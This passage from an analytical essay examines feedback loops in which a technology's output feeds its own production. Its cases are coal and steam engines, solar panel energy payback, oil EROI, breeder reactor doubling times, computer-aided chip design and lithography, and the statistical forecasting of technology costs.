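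Rebound can strengthen an input loop if producers learn from larger sales, but if the input is mined, rebound also brings the limits of supply closer. British coal consumption was growing by about 3.5% a year, and Jevons calculated that at this rate it would rise from 84 million tons in 1861 to 2.6 billion a century later. Total consumption over that century would exceed all the coal that geologists then thought lay within 4,000 feet of the surface. Jevons expected growth to slow long before the mines ran out, because deeper and hotter workings would make British coal more expensive than coal in other countries. Oil producers later faced a similar problem, as they had to use more energy to extract each barrel.

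Jevons's projection of coal consumption was far too high. British output peaked in 1913 at just under 300 million tons. He was closer on costs. Output per British miner began to fall in the 1880s, probably mainly because the thicker and shallower seams were running out. By then engines had improved about tenfold since Newcomen's day, but pumping was only a few percent of the cost of coal, and men still cut nearly all the coal by hand.

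## Energy sources that must repay the energy used to build them

A coal mine's steam engine was worth running only if it helped to raise more coal than it burned. Every energy source must likewise supply more energy than it takes to build and operate. Engineers can measure this feedback in joules rather than money, so cartels and taxes don't distort the measurements as they do the record of coal prices. The best-documented cases are solar panels, oil wells and breeder reactors (nuclear reactors that make more fuel than they burn).

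The *energy payback time* is how long an energy system must run to produce the energy used to build it. The *energy return on investment*, or EROI, is the energy a source delivers over its life divided by the energy invested in it. Nearly all the energy invested in a solar panel goes into building it, so its EROI is roughly its life divided by its payback time. A panel with a 20-year life and a one-year payback time has an EROI of 20.

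### How payback time limits growth

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company owns solar panels that produce 100 units of energy a year and took 200 units to make, so their energy payback time is two years. If the company uses a whole year's output to make more panels, its stock grows by 50%, but it has no energy left to sell. To grow faster, it would have to buy energy. If it grows by only 20%, the new panels take 40 units and it can sell the other 60.

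More generally, an industry with energy payback time T that grows at rate g uses a fraction gT of its energy output to build new capacity, so it cannot grow faster than 1/T on its own energy. As with robots that build robots, a lag before new capacity starts producing lowers this limit. With a one-year payback time, a six-month lag lowers it from 100% a year to 70%. Some hypothetical designs for fully automated solar industries have payback times of days, and the lag would limit their growth far more than the payback time.

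The limit applies only to an industry that must run on the energy it produces. Solar manufacturers never had to, because they could buy power from coal and gas plants.

### Solar panels

*Re-assessment of net energy production and greenhouse gas emissions avoidance* (Louwen, van Sark and colleagues, 2016) has the longest record, drawn from 40 studies of solar systems published between 1976 and 2014. It found that energy payback times at a standard sunny site fell from around five years in 1992 to about one year for the best recent systems. Averages from studies published between 2005 and 2013 were still 3.1 years for polycrystalline silicon panels and 4.1 years for monocrystalline ones, which need more energy to make. Fthenakis, Leccisi and Raugei (2020), in *Solar cell energy payback times and environmental issues*, warn that many estimates rest on outdated data from old systems. Solar technology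 changes so fast that an average over a decade describes panels that are no longer made.

The time a solar panel takes to generate the energy used to make it depends about as much on its location as on the decade it was made. pv magazine's *India offers fastest energy payback for rooftop PV* (2021) reports calculations by Fraunhofer ISE, a German solar research institute, for the same Chinese-made panel on roofs in different countries. Its energy payback time would be 0.44 years in India and 1.42 years in Canada. The institute's latest *Photovoltaics Report*, by Philipps and Warmuth (2026), gives about one year, depending on location, for panels that last about 20 years. They attribute the shorter payback time to using less silicon per watt. Commercial panels have also become more efficient, converting just under 25% of sunlight into electricity, compared with 17% ten years earlier.

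These figures depend on an accounting convention. Judging by their numbers, Louwen and colleagues seem to credit each unit of solar electricity with the roughly three units of fuel energy that a power station would have burned to generate it. This is fair if the factory also runs on electricity, because the same conversion then applies to the energy it uses. But if a factory burns fuel for heat and would have to replace it with electric heat from its own panels, the panels could take up to three times as long to generate that part of the energy.

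The price of solar panels fell much faster than the energy used to make them. Louwen and colleagues put the price at almost $100 per watt in 1975 and about $0.65 at the end of 2014. Over the same period, installed capacity doubled more than 17 times, from less than one megawatt to almost 180 gigawatts. With each doubling, the price fell by 20% and the energy needed to make a system fell by 12 or 13%. If that energy trend held for the whole period, the energy needed per watt fell about tenfold while the price fell about 150-fold. Philipps and Warmuth now put the price decline at 26.7% per doubling, a steeper decline than for most other technologies. By 2024, Chinese factories were selling panels for around 10 cents a watt.

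The price stopped falling for a time around 2008, when purified silicon was scarce, and then dropped below the trend when manufacturers had built too many factories. Energy use had little to do with either episode.

### When the solar industry became a net producer

Installed solar capacity grew by an average of 45% a year between 1975 and 2015. With a payback time of five years, gT would be 2.25, so an industry growing that fast would use more than twice the energy its panels produced. Some researchers worried that solar power was a growing drain on the world's energy supply. Louwen and colleagues cite an earlier calculation that growth should not exceed about 7% a year for monocrystalline panels. They object that the calculation was based on a fixed figure for the energy needed to make a panel, when that energy kept falling.

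Michael Dale and Sally Benson of Stanford University estimated when the solar photovoltaic industry began producing more energy than it used. According to pv magazine's *New research suggests PV industry is a net electricity producer* (2013), the industry had used 75% more energy than it produced five years earlier, and probably became a net producer in 2012. Most of the energy used for the industry's growth came from fossil fuels, according to Golden's *Global solar photovoltaic industry is likely now a net energy producer* (2013).

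An industry that produces more energy than it uses in a given year may still have a deficit from earlier years. Dale and Benson expected solar power to make up its deficit before 2020. Louwen and colleagues, who used a longer run of studies and counted primary energy where Dale and Benson had counted electricity, found that it had probably done so by about 2011. With 95% probability, this happened between 1997 and 2015 under realistic assumptions about how well installed panels performed, or between 2009 and 2018 under pessimistic ones. Even the latest of these dates has long passed. If capacity now grows by 27% a year, the rate Philipps and Warmuth give for the market, and panels take one year to generate the energy used to make them, the industry uses about 27% of its output to grow and can deliver the rest.

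### Panel factories that ran on their own panels

At least one manufacturer tried to make solar panels using solar power generated at the same site. In 1981 the American company Solarex built a panel factory in Frederick, Maryland, with what was then the world's largest solar array on its sloping roof, according to Clean Energy Authority's *BP Solar to close iconic solar-powered building, refocus solar efforts*. A visitor who toured it in 1983 recalled in *BP Solar Photovoltaic Manufacturing Plant Closes* (2010) that people called it a "solar breeder" because it used solar panels to make more of them.

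Energy Central's *Solar Re-onshoring* puts the capacity of the Solarex roofs at 200 kilowatts. Even with the five-year energy payback of the early 1990s, an array of that size would have produced only enough energy each year to make 40 kilowatts of new panels. A factory making one megawatt of panels a year would have needed a five-megawatt array, 25 times the size of the one at Frederick, which was therefore mainly a demonstration.

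The oil company BP later bought the business, moved production to countries including India and China, and closed the site. Its spokesman blamed a squeezed market for panels and cuts in subsidies. A factory with free electricity would have faced the same competition from cheaper plants abroad. In 2009, Japanese researchers proposed a much larger scheme, the Sahara Solar Breeder. It would have used solar power to turn desert sand into silicon and the silicon into panels, then used the panels' output to build more factories. It was meant to supply half the world's electricity by 2050, but it never got beyond research.

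### Oil wells

Oil companies use energy to drill, pump and refine, and much of it comes from their own oil and gas. As a field empties, its pressure drops and more water comes up with the oil, so each barrel takes more energy to produce. Megan Guilford, Charles Hall and colleagues tracked this in a 2011 paper, based mainly on the US census of mineral industries from 1919 to 2007. The energy in newly discovered oil and gas fell from 1,200 times the energy spent on finding it to 5 times. The return on production fell much less, from about 20 times the energy spent in 1919 to 1972 to about 8 times in 1982. It recovered to about 17 times from 1986 to 2002, and then fell to about 11.

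The fifty steady years suggest that better drilling and pumping roughly offset the loss of the easiest fields, although the size of either effect cannot be determined from a flat line, as with British coal. The recovery after 1982 is weaker evidence of better technology. Drilling peaked that year after a boom, and Guilford and colleagues found that returns were lower whenever companies drilled more, probably because they were trying poorer prospects. The average return could therefore have risen after the boom even if methods had not improved.

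Technology can also keep oil flowing while lowering the energy return. Adam Brandt, an energy researcher at Stanford, modelled 306 Californian oil fields in a 2011 study and found that their EROI, with refining and transport included, fell from about 6.5 in 1955 to about 3.5 in 2005. Most of the decline came from the steam that operators pumped underground to thin heavy oil that would otherwise hardly move. Operators accepted the lower return because they made most of the steam by burning natural gas, which is worth less per joule than oil. Many later recovered part of the loss by generating both electricity and steam from the same gas.

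An EROI of 3.5 means that producers use 0.29 joules for each joule they produce, compared with 0.05 at an EROI of 20. If a source supplies all of its own energy, it must produce EROI/(EROI − 1) joules for each joule that reaches customers. This is the loop multiplier of the price model, with 1/EROI as the loop gain. The multiplier is 1.05 at an EROI of 20, 1.4 at 3.5, and 2 at 2. The loop is therefore stronger for sources with a poor return. It magnifies small improvements in their methods, because these also save energy on the source's own supply, and it magnifies the effects of depletion in the same way.

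### Breeder reactors

Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, which ordinary reactors split to release energy. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which turns into plutonium-239 when it absorbs a neutron. Plutonium-239 can also fuel a reactor. *Fast Breeder Reactor Programs* (Cochran, Feiveson and colleagues, 2010) describes the usual breeder design, a core of plutonium and uranium inside a blanket of uranium-238 that catches escaping neutrons. Fast neutrons release more new neutrons when they split plutonium, so designers cooled the core with liquid sodium instead of water, which slows neutrons down.

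The breeding ratio is the amount of new fuel a reactor makes for each unit it consumes. The fuel *doubling time* is how long the reactor takes to build up enough surplus to start a second one. That surplus must cover both the second reactor's core and the fuel tied up in reprocessing, the chemical separation of plutonium from spent fuel. For example, a reactor might have 3,000 kilograms of plutonium in its core and another 1,000 in reprocessing. If it consumes 1,000 kilograms a year and has a breeding ratio of 1.2, its surplus is 200 kilograms a year, so it needs 20 years to make the 4,000 kilograms for a second reactor. If many such reactors pool their surplus and each new one starts breeding immediately, the total stock grows by 5% a year and doubles in about 14 years.

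*Clinch River Breeder Reactor breeding characteristics*, an analysis of a planned American demonstration plant, found that fuel held up or lost in reprocessing strongly affects the doubling time when the breeding ratio is low, but that losses matter much less above 1.2. Suppose that half the core in the example is reprocessed each year and 2% of that half, or 30 kilograms, is lost. At a ratio of 1.2, the doubling time rises from 20 years to nearly 24. At a ratio of 1.05, the surplus falls from 50 kilograms to 20, and the doubling time rises from 80 years to 200.

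Planners cared about doubling times because they expected the world's nuclear capacity to double every decade. In 1975 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal spending for the US Congress, reviewed the US breeder programme. Its report, *The Liquid Metal Fast Breeder Reactor Program*, records an official projection of 186 commercial breeders in the United States by 2000 and 1,178 by 2019. The auditors were sceptical because a reactor took eight to ten years to build, so power companies would have had to commit money years before anyone had tested the main components at full size. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the programme until 1975, had projected about 2,000 gigawatts of American nuclear capacity for 2008, but the actual figure was about 100 gigawatts, none of it from breeders.

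The uranium shortage that breeders were meant to solve never came, because there were so few reactors and prospectors found more uranium. Cochran and colleagues calculate that uranium at $130 per kilogram added 0.3 cents to the cost of a kilowatt-hour, or about 5% of the cost of power from a new conventional reactor. Even on optimistic assumptions, they argue, a breeder would cost 25% more to build, which would add 1.3 cents per kilowatt-hour, more than the 0.3 cents it could save on uranium. American estimates from 1977 implied that uranium would have to cost between $450 and $1,350 per kilogram for breeders to be economical. Outside two price peaks, it had cost less than $50.

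Given their forecasts, the programmes' supporters had a reasonable argument. Stauffer, Palmer and Wyckoff, from Harvard, General Electric and a Chicago power company, calculated that a utility would probably choose a breeder even at twice the capital cost of a conventional reactor. They expected uranium to reach $100 a pound, or $220 per kilogram, by 2000–2005.

The plants also ran badly. Sodium burns in air and reacts violently with water, so leaks caused fires and repairs took months or years. France's Superphénix, the only commercial-sized breeder, produced less than 7% of what it could have generated at continuous full power. If a breeder's doubling time is 20 years at 80% of full output, which conventional reactors achieve, it is more than 200 years at 7%. Breeders also faced a political objection, because the separated plutonium can be used in weapons, and India tested a nuclear device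 in 1974 with plutonium from its breeder programme. Congress ended the Clinch River project in 1983, after its estimated cost had risen from $0.7 billion to more than $4 billion.

Russia and India, which still worried about uranium supply, kept developing breeder reactors. Gennadi Pshakin, who wrote the chapter on Russia for Cochran and colleagues, did not share their pessimism about breeders. Russia's BN-600 reactor has run fairly reliably since 1980, despite 14 sodium fires by 1997. India expected to finish a 500-megawatt prototype in 2010. Sixteen years later, *While the World Watched Iran, India Quietly Made a Nuclear Breakthrough* (Pereira, 2026) was still reporting progress on a fuel-producing reactor as news. An American test reactor had shown in the 1950s that breeding works, and the unsolved problem was doing it cheaply, but Pereira described such a reactor as long considered almost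 impossible.

### Why a good energy return may hardly change the price

The breeder reactor was in theory the most complete of these loops, since it could get a hundred times as much fuel from a kilogram of uranium. But even a perfect breeder would have saved its owner only about 5% of the cost of power. Solar panels succeeded even while they were using more energy than they produced, because government support, such as guaranteed prices in Germany, created a market in which manufacturers learned to make them cheaply. Oil producers kept drilling as their energy returns fell because customers would pay for the fuel.

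The loop gain for solar power follows from its energy payback time, the price of its electricity and the cost of financing. At an interest rate of 5%, an owner who spreads the cost of a system over 20 years pays about 8% of it each year. Philipps and Warmuth put the typical cost of electricity from large solar plants at 4 euro cents per kilowatt-hour. Maintenance aside, a system that produces one kilowatt-hour a year therefore costs about 50 cents to build. With a one-year energy payback time, making the system also takes one kilowatt-hour, worth 4 cents, or 8% of the cost of building it. If solar plants supplied all of that energy, the loop gain would be 0.08 and the multiplier 1.09. This is close to the 1.06 for steam engines and coal, even though solar panels can in principle generate enough energy in a year to double their number.

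The gain was even smaller in 1975. If making a system then took ten times as much energy, it took about 13 kilowatt-hours per watt by the same calculation. At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, that energy would have cost 65 cents, less than 1% of what the panel alone cost. Energy's share of the cost has grown since then because manufacturers cut their other costs faster. If AI or other automation makes solar plants much cheaper to build without reducing the energy needed to build them, that share will rise further and the loop will become stronger.

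## Computers used to design and make computers

Factories use machine tools, such as lathes, drills and milling machines, to cut the metal parts of more machine tools. These tools therefore feed back as equipment, whereas solar panels, oil and plutonium feed back as energy. In *Technological Change in the Machine Tool Industry, 1840–1910* (1963), the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg studied how improvements in machine tools spread. Makers of guns, sewing machines, bicycles and cars sold very different products but had to cut metal in similar ways, so they ran into the same problems. A toolmaker who solved a problem for one of them could sell the solution to the others. During the American Civil War, for example, workers at a Rhode Island gun factory were filing the spiral grooves of drill bits by hand. The toolmaker Brown & Sharpe built a milling machine to cut the grooves, and soon sold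 it to factories of many kinds, including some that made tools.

Industries outside the loop therefore paid for much of the improvement in machine tools, as the video game industry later did for graphics processors. Bresnahan (2019), in *Technological change in ICT in light of ideas first learned*, applies Rosenberg's ideas to computing and notes that in some parts of that industry the main customer is a technologist. Chip designers, for example, buy computers and software to design the chips for the next computers.

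### From the drawing board to automatic design

The first chip designers worked with pencil and paper, and draughtsmen cut the pattern for each layer out of red film. IBM was an early exception. According to the Computer History Museum's *Computer Aided Design Tools Developed for ICs*, by 1966 its engineers could enter a circuit on a screen and have a program check it for errors and convert it into patterns for masks, the stencils through which light prints each layer.

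Gelsinger, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, in *Coping with the Complexity of Microprocessor Design at Intel*, describe chip design at the company that made most of the processors for personal computers. In the 1970s Intel's engineers could simulate a circuit before making it, using a version of SPICE, a program from the University of California, Berkeley, that calculated how voltages changed over time. It could handle only up to a few hundred transistors, while Intel's 8086 processor of 1978 had 29,000. Lattin (1979), in *VLSI Design Methodology*, warned that a chip with 100,000 transistors, which he expected by 1982, would take 60 man-years to design with the methods of the day.

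Intel's engineers worked around the limit on simulation by ignoring most of the electrical detail. They wrote programs that described only which values a chip stored and how these changed at each tick of its clock. In 1978 they wrote such a program for a maths chip after drawing its circuits, but for the 80286 processor, which came out in 1982, they wrote the program first and translated it into circuit diagrams by hand.

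Intel adopted automatic layout with the 386, in 1985. It built much of the chip's control logic from a library of standard cells, and a program placed them. The program used simulated annealing, which makes random changes to a layout and keeps those that shorten the wiring. Early on, it also keeps some that lengthen the wiring, so that the search doesn't get stuck on a mediocre arrangement. The program ran on an IBM mainframe, and more computer time gave better layouts.

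Intel added logic synthesis for the 486 in 1989. A program turned the written description of the control logic into a network of gates, and other programs turned the gates into a layout. Engineers still drew the arithmetic circuits by hand. At Lattin's rate, the 486's 1.2 million transistors would have taken 720 man-years. Intel did the work with about 100 people in three years, partly because many of the transistors were in a repetitive block of memory.

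Verification, or checking that a design does what it should, was harder to automate. For the Pentium, in 1993, Intel wrote software that proved mathematically that hand-drawn circuits matched the written description, so it no longer had to run simulations to check that they matched. But the description could be wrong, and the work of checking it grew faster than the processor did. The first Pentiums reached customers with an error in division. Gelsinger and colleagues report that, years later, simulating written descriptions still took more than 80% of Intel's design computing.

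Intel's engineers designed the 486 on 386 machines and the Pentium on 486 machines. The lag in this part of the loop was therefore about four years, the time between one processor and the next. The engineers also wrote software that ran simulations on idle workstations at Intel sites around the world.

### What design would have cost without the tools

The best-known estimates of the value of design tools come from the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), an industry-wide forecast of what chipmakers would need over the following fifteen years. ITRS's *Design* (2001) estimated that designing a chip for a handheld computer cost $15 million in 2001 and would have cost $342 million without the innovations of the previous eight years.

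The estimate depends almost entirely on how many logic gates a designer could complete in a year. The research firm Gartner Dataquest estimated that number for 1990 and then for each innovation.

| Innovation | Year | Gates per designer per year |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1990 | 4,000 |
| In-house software for placing and wiring cells | 1993 | 5,550 |
| Engineers who each handle several stages of design | 1995 | 9,090 |
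| Reuse of small blocks from earlier designs | 1997 | 40,000 |
| Reuse of large blocks | 1999 | 56,000 |
| Integrated software from written description to layout | 2001 | 91,000 |

The chip had 3 million gates, so designing it would take 33 designer-years at the 2001 rate and 750 at the 1990 rate. ITRS multiplied these figures by the yearly cost of an engineer and their software, which came to about $460,000 in 2001 under its assumptions. Software made up a third of that cost.

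Productivity rose 23-fold over the period, but only two of the five innovations were software, and together they account for a factor of 2.3. The remaining factor of ten came from reusing old designs and reorganising the work. Without the two software innovations, the chip would have cost about $34 million to design. These figures understate software's contribution, because standard cells and synthesis made blocks much easier to reuse, and because designers in 1990 already had simulation and automatic layout.

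The data were also weak. A commentary on the industry website Design & Reuse reports complaints that a famous ITRS chart of design costs came from one company's figures for a single design. A Japanese working group estimated that designers in 1999 were six times as productive as Gartner Dataquest thought. And no one would have paid $342 million to design a chip for a handheld computer. Companies would have made a simpler one, as ITRS acknowledged, so customers would have lost much less than $327 million per design.

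Design costs stayed under control for a while. The 2003 edition of the ITRS still called them the greatest threat to the industry's progress, but the 2009 edition put the hardware portion at $15.7 million, almost the same as in 2001, though chips had become far more complex. More recent figures are much higher. Tom's Hardware's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design* questions its headline figure because large companies reuse so much earlier work and the estimate assumes traditional design methods. But it says such companies often spend hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars on a new family of chips.

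### Correcting the printed pattern

Computers also became necessary for making chips. A chipmaker prints each layer by shining light through a mask onto a silicon wafer. For about two decades, the most advanced machines used light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, eventually to print features far smaller than that. At this scale, light spreads as it passes the edges of the mask, which rounds corners and makes lines too wide or too narrow.

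Computational lithography corrects for this by changing the mask. Software predicts what a mask will print, compares the result with the intended pattern, adjusts the edges of the mask's shapes, and repeats until the two match. The most thorough version, inverse lithography, divides the mask into pixels and works backwards from the pattern the designer wants. Semiconductor Engineering's *Speeding Up Computational Lithography With The Power And Parallelism Of GPUs* reports that computing one such mask can occupy more than 10,000 processor cores for several days. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2022, needed 89 masks, according to AnandTech's *NVIDIA's cuLitho to Speed Up Computational Lithography for 2nm and Beyond*.

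Each generation of chips has more shapes to correct and usually more masks, and the software has to account for more physical effects. Krishnapura, Achuthan and colleagues (2025), in *IT@Intel Data Center Strategy*, report that Intel's computing capacity for this last stage of design grew 631-fold between about 2005 and 2024. It doubled every two years, about as fast as the number of transistors on a chip. Some of the growth may reflect more designs, but Intel needed the gains from better computers just to keep printing chips.

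Better algorithms slowed the increase. Word and Zhang, engineers at the software company Mentor Graphics, explain that an older method simulated selected points on the chip, and its run time rose exponentially as features shrank. A newer method simulated the whole pattern in frames, and its run time rose only linearly.

The correction was worth paying for because the alternatives cost much more. Buehler-Garcia (2026), in *Scaling Computational Lithography with GPUs & AI*, argues that each advance in correction let chipmakers get another generation from their existing machines for a fraction of the price of new ones. He works for Synopsys, which sells the software, but the comparison is plausible because a new lithography machine can cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

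Engineers also use computers to develop the manufacturing process. HPCwire's *Moore's Law* (2016), an article by an Intel process designer, describes a transistor simulation that needed 20,000 cores for about a day to calculate ten points on a current-voltage curve.

### Computing's share of the cost of a chip

Chipmakers have spent a steady share of their revenue on design software. In *Chapter 2* of a history of the industry, Rhines (2019), who ran Mentor Graphics for many years, puts that share at about 2% for the previous 25 years, as part of a research budget of about 14%. According to a companion chapter on SemiWiki, the share rose to 2% during the 1980s, as software replaced labour, and then stopped rising because companies budgeted for it at that level. Smith (2023), in *Wall Street Current View of EDA Industry with Jay Vleeschhouwer*, gives software revenue of more than $11.5 billion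 for 2022, or 2% of chip sales of about $574 billion.

The cost of the computers themselves is harder to estimate, but Intel's records show that spending on design computing hardly changed as a share of revenue between 2010 and 2024. The amount of design computing grew 35-fold over that period, but the cost per unit of computing fell by 96%, according to Krishnapura and colleagues. Total spending on it rose by only 33%, while Intel's revenue rose by 22%. Some of the fall in unit cost came from better management, such as keeping servers busier, rather than from better chips.

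Intel doesn't publish how much it spends on its own computing. It had about 464,000 servers in 2025, most of them small machines for design work. If each cost $2,000 to $5,000 and lasted four years, and if servers made up about 35% of the cost of running the data centres, as they do in those used for design, Intel would spend $0.7 billion to $1.6 billion a year, or 1 to 3% of revenue. With another 2% for software, the own-use share is 3 to 5%, excluding the computers built into factory equipment. Intel's share is probably higher than that of most of the industry, because it both designs complicated processors and makes them.

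Even if chips made up the whole cost of a computer, the loop gain would be at most 0.05 and the multiplier 1.05, about the same as for steam and coal. In the price model, a constant gain also means a constant pace of improvement. Computing became vastly cheaper while its share of chipmakers' budgets stayed the same, as happens when the elasticity of substitution is close to one.

These shares are a poor measure of what chipmakers would lose without computers. No one could make an advanced chip without computational lithography, for example. Nvidia estimates that it takes tens of billions of processor hours a year, according to AnandTech. At an assumed price of 2 cents an hour, 30 billion hours would cost $600 million, or about 0.1% of the industry's sales.

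### Why Moore's law did not speed up

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Intel's first processor had 2,300 transistors in 1971 and the Pentium had 3.1 million in 1993, a doubling every 2.1 years. Nvidia's Rubin processor of 2026 has 336 billion across two large pieces of silicon, which is a doubling every 2.0 years since the Pentium, or every 2.1 years if only one piece is counted. The pace stayed the same during this time even though design software went from drawing aid to near-complete automation of layout and computers became many thousands of times more powerful.

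One likely reason is that manufacturing set the pace. The number of transistors available to a designer depends on how finely a fab can print, and better layout software doesn't get the next fab running sooner. The 2001 ITRS reported that the number of available transistors was growing faster than designers' ability to use them, and that spending on manufacturing technology far exceeded spending on design technology. New fabs take years to build, and chipmakers and their suppliers planned around a shared timetable, so a company that was ready early would have had to wait for the equipment.

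Automation was also partial. Whenever software took over the slowest task, another task became the slowest. By 2001, microprocessor teams had twice as many verification engineers as designers. People also took time to adapt. Layout staff on the Pentium had a new editing program but kept drawing shapes the old way. Their productivity tripled within weeks once Intel trained them and added some automation.

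A third explanation is that each generation of chips was harder to design and make than the last, so better tools went into maintaining the pace of progress. The growth of computational lithography and the large increase in research effort that Moore's law required are good evidence for this. Even so, growth in transistor density has slowed. Buehler-Garcia's slides, citing the chipmaker TSMC, show density rising by only about 20% per generation recently.

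All three explanations predict roughly the same steady line, and the leading chipmakers adopted similar tools at similar times, so there is no comparison group without them. Without any automation, the line would certainly have bent. At Lattin's rate of 60 man-years per 100,000 transistors, Rubin would have taken 200 million man-years to design. Companies would instead have made simpler chips, or chips that repeated the same few blocks.

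Memory chips consist mostly of repeated circuits, so they need much less logic design than processors do. Yet Cadence, a design software company, reports that their cost per transistor has fallen further than that of other chips. Across all chips, revenue per transistor fell by about 32% a year from 1954 to 2019. Nearly all of those transistors are in memory, so this decline owes more to manufacturing and volume than to automated design. But memory makers also use computational lithography, so comparing memory chips with processors doesn't show how much that technique has reduced costs.

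The steady pace of progress puts a rough limit on how much computers helped with research. Progress would have accelerated if r, the returns to research, multiplied by φ, computers' contribution to research, had exceeded one. Chipmakers were also adding engineers and laboratories, which should have made any acceleration easier to see. Forethought's historical estimate of r is about 5, which implies that φ was below about 0.2.

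That limit is loose. Estimates of r usually compare progress with spending on research, so they may already include some of the help that researchers got from better computers, in which case the true r is lower and φ could have been higher. The limit also fails if the shared timetable held back progress that research would have allowed. And it applies to software that calculated, drew and checked, while engineers decided what to build and fabs tested new processes on real wafers. If AI takes over those decisions, φ could rise well above anything in this record, but wafers would still take weeks to pass through the fab.

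## What cost records across many technologies show

Judging whether the price of one technology, such as coal or solar panels, changed at a normal pace requires comparing it with others. Researchers have therefore pooled cost records from dozens of technologies to learn which costs fall, how fast, and how far ahead anyone can predict them. The pooled records also help estimate two quantities in the loop models: how much cheaper an input gets when customers buy more of it, and the returns to research, r.

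### How predictable costs are

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected yearly costs and production for 62 technologies, from transistors and aluminium to beer, over periods of 10 to 39 years. They tested six formulas for predicting costs. The best known are Wright's law, in which cost depends on cumulative production, and a generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year regardless of production. The others used annual production or combined several quantities. For a series of past years, the team fitted each formula to the data up to that year and compared its forecasts with the actual costs in later years.

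Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. A formula that combined time with cumulative production fitted past costs well, but its forecasts were so poor that it was dropped from the final comparison.

Forecast errors grew quickly as the forecasts extended further into the future. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11.

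Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, explained this growth in errors with a simple model, which they tested on 53 technologies. Each year the logarithm of cost falls by a fixed amount, plus or minus a random shock of typical size σ. If a forecaster has m years of data and looks τ years ahead, the variance of the error is

σ²(τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from new shocks, which accumulate. The second comes from estimating the trend from a short record, and it dominates once the forecast covers more years than the record does. For example, with shocks of 10% a year and ten years of data, a forecast is typically wrong by a factor of 1.6 after ten years and 2.2 after twenty. Once Farmer and Lafond adjusted for σ, m and τ, the errors for very different technologies followed a single distribution. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience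 curves predict technological progress?*, extended the method to Wright's law with 51 technologies and found that it worked reasonably well, though they assumed that the forecaster knew future production.

These samples probably make progress look more regular than it is. Nagy and colleagues used every record they could find with at least ten consecutive years of cost and production data, and products that fail early rarely have records that long. For energy, however, forecasts have mostly been too pessimistic about costs. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of the field, describes a 2021 test on six energy technologies in which both experts and statistical models tended to predict slower cost reductions than occurred.

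### Learning or the passage of time

Wright's and Moore's laws perform so similarly because production usually grows exponentially. Suppose cumulative production doubles every four years and each doubling cuts cost by 20%. Cost then falls by 20% every four years, so the data fit both laws equally well. Nagy and colleagues found roughly this pattern in almost all their records.

But which law is right matters a great deal for an input loop. If Wright's law describes a real cause, AI developers make later chips cheaper by buying more chips now, whereas if costs fall only with time, their purchases don't affect what later chips cost.

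A learning curve can appear even when production does nothing to lower costs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that advances in basic science alone cut a product's cost by 5% a year. Each 1% cut in price raises sales by 1.5%, and sales would have grown by 2.5% a year anyway. Production then grows by 10% a year, and an analyst who plots cost against production finds that cost falls by 29% with each doubling of production.

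Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer's *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (2020) studies American military production in the Second World War, because demand in that period did not depend on price. Orders followed the needs of the battlefield, and output rose steeply, levelled off and then fell. The data include 152 monthly series on labour productivity and the overall change in unit cost for more than 500 products. Ford's output of M-20 armoured cars, for example, peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring, but the labour needed per car kept falling as the total built went up.

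*Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022) attributes about half of the fall in costs across all its data to experience and half to a time trend, with large differences between products. "Experience" covers anything that grows along with cumulative output, including new machinery. An earlier study of Liberty cargo ships found that investment in equipment explained much of what looked like learning by workers. Ilzetzki's *Learning by Necessity*, a study of wartime aircraft production, found that productivity gains were concentrated in plants that were short of capacity, so pressure to meet orders may have mattered as well as practice.

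This evidence comes from vehicles, ships and munitions, not chips, but it suggests halving the usual estimates of the demand channel. In the earlier example, a 1% fall in the price of AI lowered the price of chips by 0.48%, assuming that experience caused all of the cost decline in the learning curve. If experience caused half of it, the price of chips would fall by 0.24%.

The two laws also give different forecasts when growth slows. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) extrapolates the time trend and gets a world average of about $8 per megawatt-hour for solar electricity in 2050. Using Wright's law with plausible construction scenarios, it gets $12 to $15. The second forecast is higher because solar and wind cannot keep growing at current rates, which would have them supplying all the world's useful energy by about 2036. For a young technology,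 forecasts also depend on how learning is modeled. *The structure of technological learning* (Atouife and Jenkins, 2026) found widely different cost paths for machines that split water to make hydrogen, depending on whether competing designs and regions shared their experience or learned separately.

### When one part of the cost stops falling

The parts of a technology's cost can follow quite different trends. The longest detailed example is *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (McNerney, Farmer and Trancik, 2010), which reconstructs the cost of generating electricity from coal in the United States from 1882 to 2006 and splits it into fuel, construction, and operation and maintenance.

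Between 1902 and 1970 the cost of a kilowatt-hour of coal-fired electricity fell by 90%. The cost of building a plant, per kilowatt of capacity, fell by a factor of 5.4, but this accounted for only 12% of the saving. More than half came from thermal efficiency, the share of the coal's energy that a plant turns into electricity, which rose from under 3% in the earliest plants to about a third. Another quarter came from running plants for more hours of the year. These percentages depend on what else was changing. Cheaper construction would have accounted for much more of the saving if plants had not also been running for more hours, which spread the building cost over more electricity.

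The price of coal at the mine had no trend over the whole period. McNerney and colleagues could not distinguish it statistically from a random walk, in which each year's price is last year's plus an unpredictable change. Fuel usually made up 50 to 65% of the cost of generation, so cheaper coal would have brought large savings. Power companies instead saved on fuel by burning less per kilowatt-hour.

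That source of savings ended around 1960, when the average efficiency of American plants stopped rising. Construction costs then doubled between 1970 and 1987, partly because new laws required pollution controls, and by 2006 electricity from coal cost 57% more than in 1970. McNerney and colleagues argue that even if plants became cheap again, the price of coal would limit how far the cost of power could fall. Raising efficiency from 33% to 43% would cut fuel costs by less than a quarter.

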